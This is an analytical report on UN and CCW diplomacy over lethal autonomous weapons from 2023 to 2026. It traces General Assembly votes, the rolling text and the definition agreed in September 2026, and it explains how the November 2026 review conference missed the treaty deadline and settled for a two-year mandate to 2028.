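From 2023 to 2024, votes in favour in the General Assembly rose from 152 to 166. Human Rights Watch took the result as evidence of growing support, but 17 fewer members were absent. In the First Committee, where 177 states took part both times, support fell by three votes and abstentions rose by five. The number of sponsors also fell, from 43 to 27. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands stopped sponsoring but still voted in favour, while Brazil became a sponsor.

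The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that Mali and Niger now supported the resolution, while North Korea joined Russia and Belarus in opposing it. Fiji, a sponsor the year before, abstained. India moved from opposition to abstention. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said that the Geneva group was already dealing with the full range of concerns.

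Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained in 2024, though none of them had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it. All six border Russia or Ukraine, and four have since left the landmine treaty. They probably did not want to encourage limits on weapons they might need against Russia, although their abstentions alone do not prove this. If that was the reason, the war in Ukraine had begun to weaken support for the resolution in Europe, where the sponsors had found many of their partners in 2023.

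### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on May 12 and 13, 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted officials from 96 countries, at least two dozen of which had not joined the CCW. The meeting thus reached some of the states its sponsors had in mind, but far fewer countries attended than the 166 that had voted to hold it.

The programme published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had a session for each of the five perspectives that the Assembly had listed in 2023, and another on regional conferences and other initiatives. In den Bosch briefed delegates on the work in Geneva. Russia had challenged campaigners' right to speak there, but the official programme in New York included Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, who spoke in the session that introduced Guterres's report.

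Much of the discussion was about human rights. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life because they remove human judgment from the decision to kill. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala asked who would be legally responsible for an unlawful attack. A court can hardly convict an operator for something the machine did unpredictably, and victims who sued the programmers would face legal obstacles. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* reports that many countries, especially in the Global South, worried about armed groups acquiring the weapons and about wars becoming more unequal.

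Participants in the technical sessions disagreed about whether better engineering could solve the problem. Malawi warned that algorithms could spread killing based on skin colour, gender or race. The UN's disarmament research institute proposed larger and more inclusive datasets to remedy bias. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, objects that this would give armies and police still more data about people who never agreed to it. Privacy International, a campaign group, raised the same concern about consent. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, pointed out that generative AI produces false results that are hard to tell from accurate ones, and argued that developers could manage these errors but not eliminate them. More inclusive data might spread a system's mistakes more evenly across groups, but it would not answer the ethical objection.

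Most of the participants wanted a treaty, according to Acheson, and some suggested that it go beyond bans and limits on use to include help for victims and repair of environmental damage. A few delegations replied that states only needed to apply existing humanitarian law faithfully. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any parallel process. Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that a process outside the Geneva group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Egypt answered that technology had developed far faster than diplomacy, and Brazil criticised governments for treating consensus as a veto even over agendas.

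The General Assembly had asked the delegates in New York to improve understanding but had given them no mandate to negotiate, so the meeting ended without a draft treaty or a plan to write one. Amnesty International urged states to use the next Assembly resolution to set up negotiations in 2026, and Stop Killer Robots also wanted another meeting in New York.

Guterres had made their case harder to win. In his video message, published in the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, he repeated the call for a treaty by 2026 but added that current work, including in the CCW, was "moving us in the right direction". That autumn, the sponsors of the draft that became resolution 80/57 asked the General Assembly to note both his call for negotiations and his encouraging remark about the CCW.

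## How the 2026 treaty deadline was missed

In autumn 2025 a little over a year remained before the Secretary-General's deadline, and no body had permission to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, but in resolution 80/57 it asked the CCW parties to finish preparing for them in Geneva. Meeting the deadline therefore depended on a conference where any one of 128 governments could block a decision.

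### Resolution 80/57

Austria introduced the draft, L.41, with 30 co-sponsors. They warned of an arms race, wars that start more easily and weapons reaching armed groups. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Assembly called on the CCW parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", with a view to negotiating later. It did not say when negotiations should start or whether the instrument should be a treaty.

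The sponsors also let the New York consultations lapse. The Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not specify where or in what form. Stop Killer Robots was extremely disappointed, given how many governments wanted a treaty. It described the text as a modest attempt to support the Geneva group without prejudging its results.

The sponsors had some reason to ask for little. Two months earlier, 42 countries had offered to negotiate within the CCW. Trying to open negotiations in New York would have undercut that offer and supported Russia's complaint that the sponsors wanted to undermine the expert group.

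Their caution did not win over the opponents. The First Committee approved the draft on November 6, 2025, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Compared with 2024, votes in favour fell by two, votes against doubled, and abstentions fell by eight. The sponsors' concessions had kept American support in 2024, but the United States, which had voted for both earlier resolutions, now joined Russia in voting against.

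### The rolling text

The expert group's mandate allowed it to discuss what the rules would say but not to decide whether they would be binding. Within this limit, In den Bosch presented a draft, collected objections and brought a revised version to the next session.

By May 2025 the rolling text opened with a description of the weapons and confirmed that humanitarian law applies to them. States would not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with the law. With any other autonomous weapon, they would maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target and how long and over what area the weapon operates. Other provisions covered testing, legal reviews, operator training and commanders' responsibility.

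The prohibition largely repeats existing law. The provisions on control would change more, because humanitarian law does not specify how closely a commander must supervise a weapon after launching it. But "context-appropriate" leaves much to each army's judgment, which probably made the phrase easier for military powers to tolerate.

Brazil delivered the 42 countries' offer at the group's session in September 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes their view that the text, though unfinished, was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later the number of countries had risen to 76, according to Human Rights Watch. The 42 had said explicitly that they wanted to negotiate within the CCW, so the count of 76 is a poor measure of support for negotiations in the General Assembly.

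In March 2026, in den Bosch acknowledged that governments would miss the deadline. The calendar alone made this almost certain, because the expert group would not finish until September and the review conference, which could authorise negotiations, would meet only six weeks before the end of the year.

The group's last session began on August 31 and ran over into Saturday, September 5, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ. China did not block the definition, although it is much broader than China's 2018 proposal.

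WOZ calls the September agreement very unspecific. Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, considered it a success, partly because few other negotiations on humanitarian law still bring the United States, China and Russia together. Both assessments are reasonable. The states agreed on what they are discussing but left the harder question of which weapons to ban for later.

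The definition also excludes software that only proposes targets for people to approve. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to select about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in 2026. One was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars. If a person approved that strike, a treaty using the September definition would not have covered it, however little time the person had to check the target.

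### The review conference

The CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that the parties start negotiations. These countries wanted a new protocol within a year, according to *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The ICRC had also asked for binding rules within a year.

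The seven states' timetable was ambitious but had a precedent in the CCW. In December 2002 the convention's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, and eleven months later they adopted a binding protocol. However, that protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and did not require any major power to give up a weapon it was counting on. Its drafters also softened many of the duties with phrases such as "where feasible".

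Guterres urged the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes him asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres was due to leave office at the end of the year, so this was one of his last chances to influence the outcome.

Russia began by raising procedural objections, as it had in 2022. It objected to the agenda on the first day, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and WOZ reports that it demanded a change to the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. From Tuesday, delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings closed to the public. Russia benefited without needing to win the dispute, because the opening day was lost and the public could no longer see which government objected to which sentence.

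The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, while Russia saw no need for a new instrument of any kind. Israel also opposed binding rules. Kommersant reports that all three governments and several others considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive.

A government that finds negotiations premature might accept them later, once the technology or the definitions are clearer, so the seven states could answer that objection by offering more time. A government that finds the proposed limits excessive would still object after a delay, and the seven states could answer that objection only by giving up part of what they wanted.

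By the middle of the week the supporters had a large majority, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* indicates. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. The increase from 76 in September may be partly because the earlier count was about a different question, negotiations based on the rolling text. Because the CCW decides by consensus, even a majority this large could only put pressure on the other states.

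Wollenmann had been working on a compromise since Monday evening. At a reception in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, he showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone. Under his proposal, the parties would prepare the way for negotiations and decide later whether the result should be legally binding or only politically binding, meaning a public promise that no court can enforce. The Peruvian diplomat nodded, and Wollenmann went on to the American and Russian representatives.

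The delegates reached agreement at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The result resembled Wollenmann's paragraph, except that some countries had refused the word "negotiate". They agreed to "elaborate" instead, Thöni explained in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026).

### A mandate until 2028

Under the new mandate, the parties have two years to draw up, by consensus, an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Thöni expects the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach remains possible.

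| Proposal at the review conference | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding protocol |
| United States | Five years | Optional guidelines |
| Mandate adopted | Two years | Undecided |

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the attention it has received. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and in December 2024 it adopted the finished treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The Geneva talks have neither advantage, so a state that opposes a treaty can take part for two years, help to weaken the text and still object at the end to making it binding.

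The new mandate still goes further than the expert group's old one, because the parties have agreed to produce the instrument itself and not just its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry described this as starting to draft. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the ministry calls the decision a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. Switzerland chaired the conference and supplied much of the compromise, so it had reason to present the result favourably.

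Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. In The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a diplomat who attended said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one remained possible and the mandate was short. Compared with the American proposal, supporters of a treaty had gained three years and kept the option of binding rules.

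The conference failed to meet the deadline. Guterres had originally asked for a finished treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target, but governments missed that deadline too.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate watered down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgent steps that such fast-moving technology required. Fihn, who now runs the advocacy group Lex International, complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC expressed regret and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

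Their main worry is that the weapons will spread in the meantime. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that individuals, criminals and armed groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. This is a strong argument for urgency, but even with a treaty, national governments would have to pass laws and control exports to keep the weapons from people and groups that can't sign it. Two years also matter less if most armies still keep a person in control. Activists told ABC News that armed forces had used drones that strike independently in a few cases, but ABC reported no widespread deployment so far.

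### The campaigners' alternative

Stop Killer Robots had prepared for this outcome in August by urging governments to go ahead with any willing states, either through the General Assembly or, as with landmines and cluster munitions, outside the UN.

The Assembly took up the subject again that autumn. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour of a fourth resolution, seven more than in the First Committee the year before. Support in New York had thus recovered, although the United States had not voted for the 2025 text. But the number of states that wanted a binding instrument, 98, is a better guide to how a vote on a treaty conference might go. If all 98 voted for a conference, opponents would need 50 votes to prevent a two-thirds majority, compared with the 35 cast against the nuclear ban conference.

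Some of the 98 may want a treaty only if the CCW negotiates it, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait. A government that walks out in 2027 would be abandoning talks it had just agreed to, and the military powers could blame it for the talks' collapse. If the conference had ended without a mandate, supporters could have argued that negotiating outside the CCW was their only option.

In 1996, after talks in Geneva produced only a partial result on landmines, Canada pursued a treaty outside the CCW. It could offer other governments a simple aim, a complete ban on one kind of weapon. Governments that want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, however, would first have to agree on which ones to prohibit, and the September definition does not settle that.
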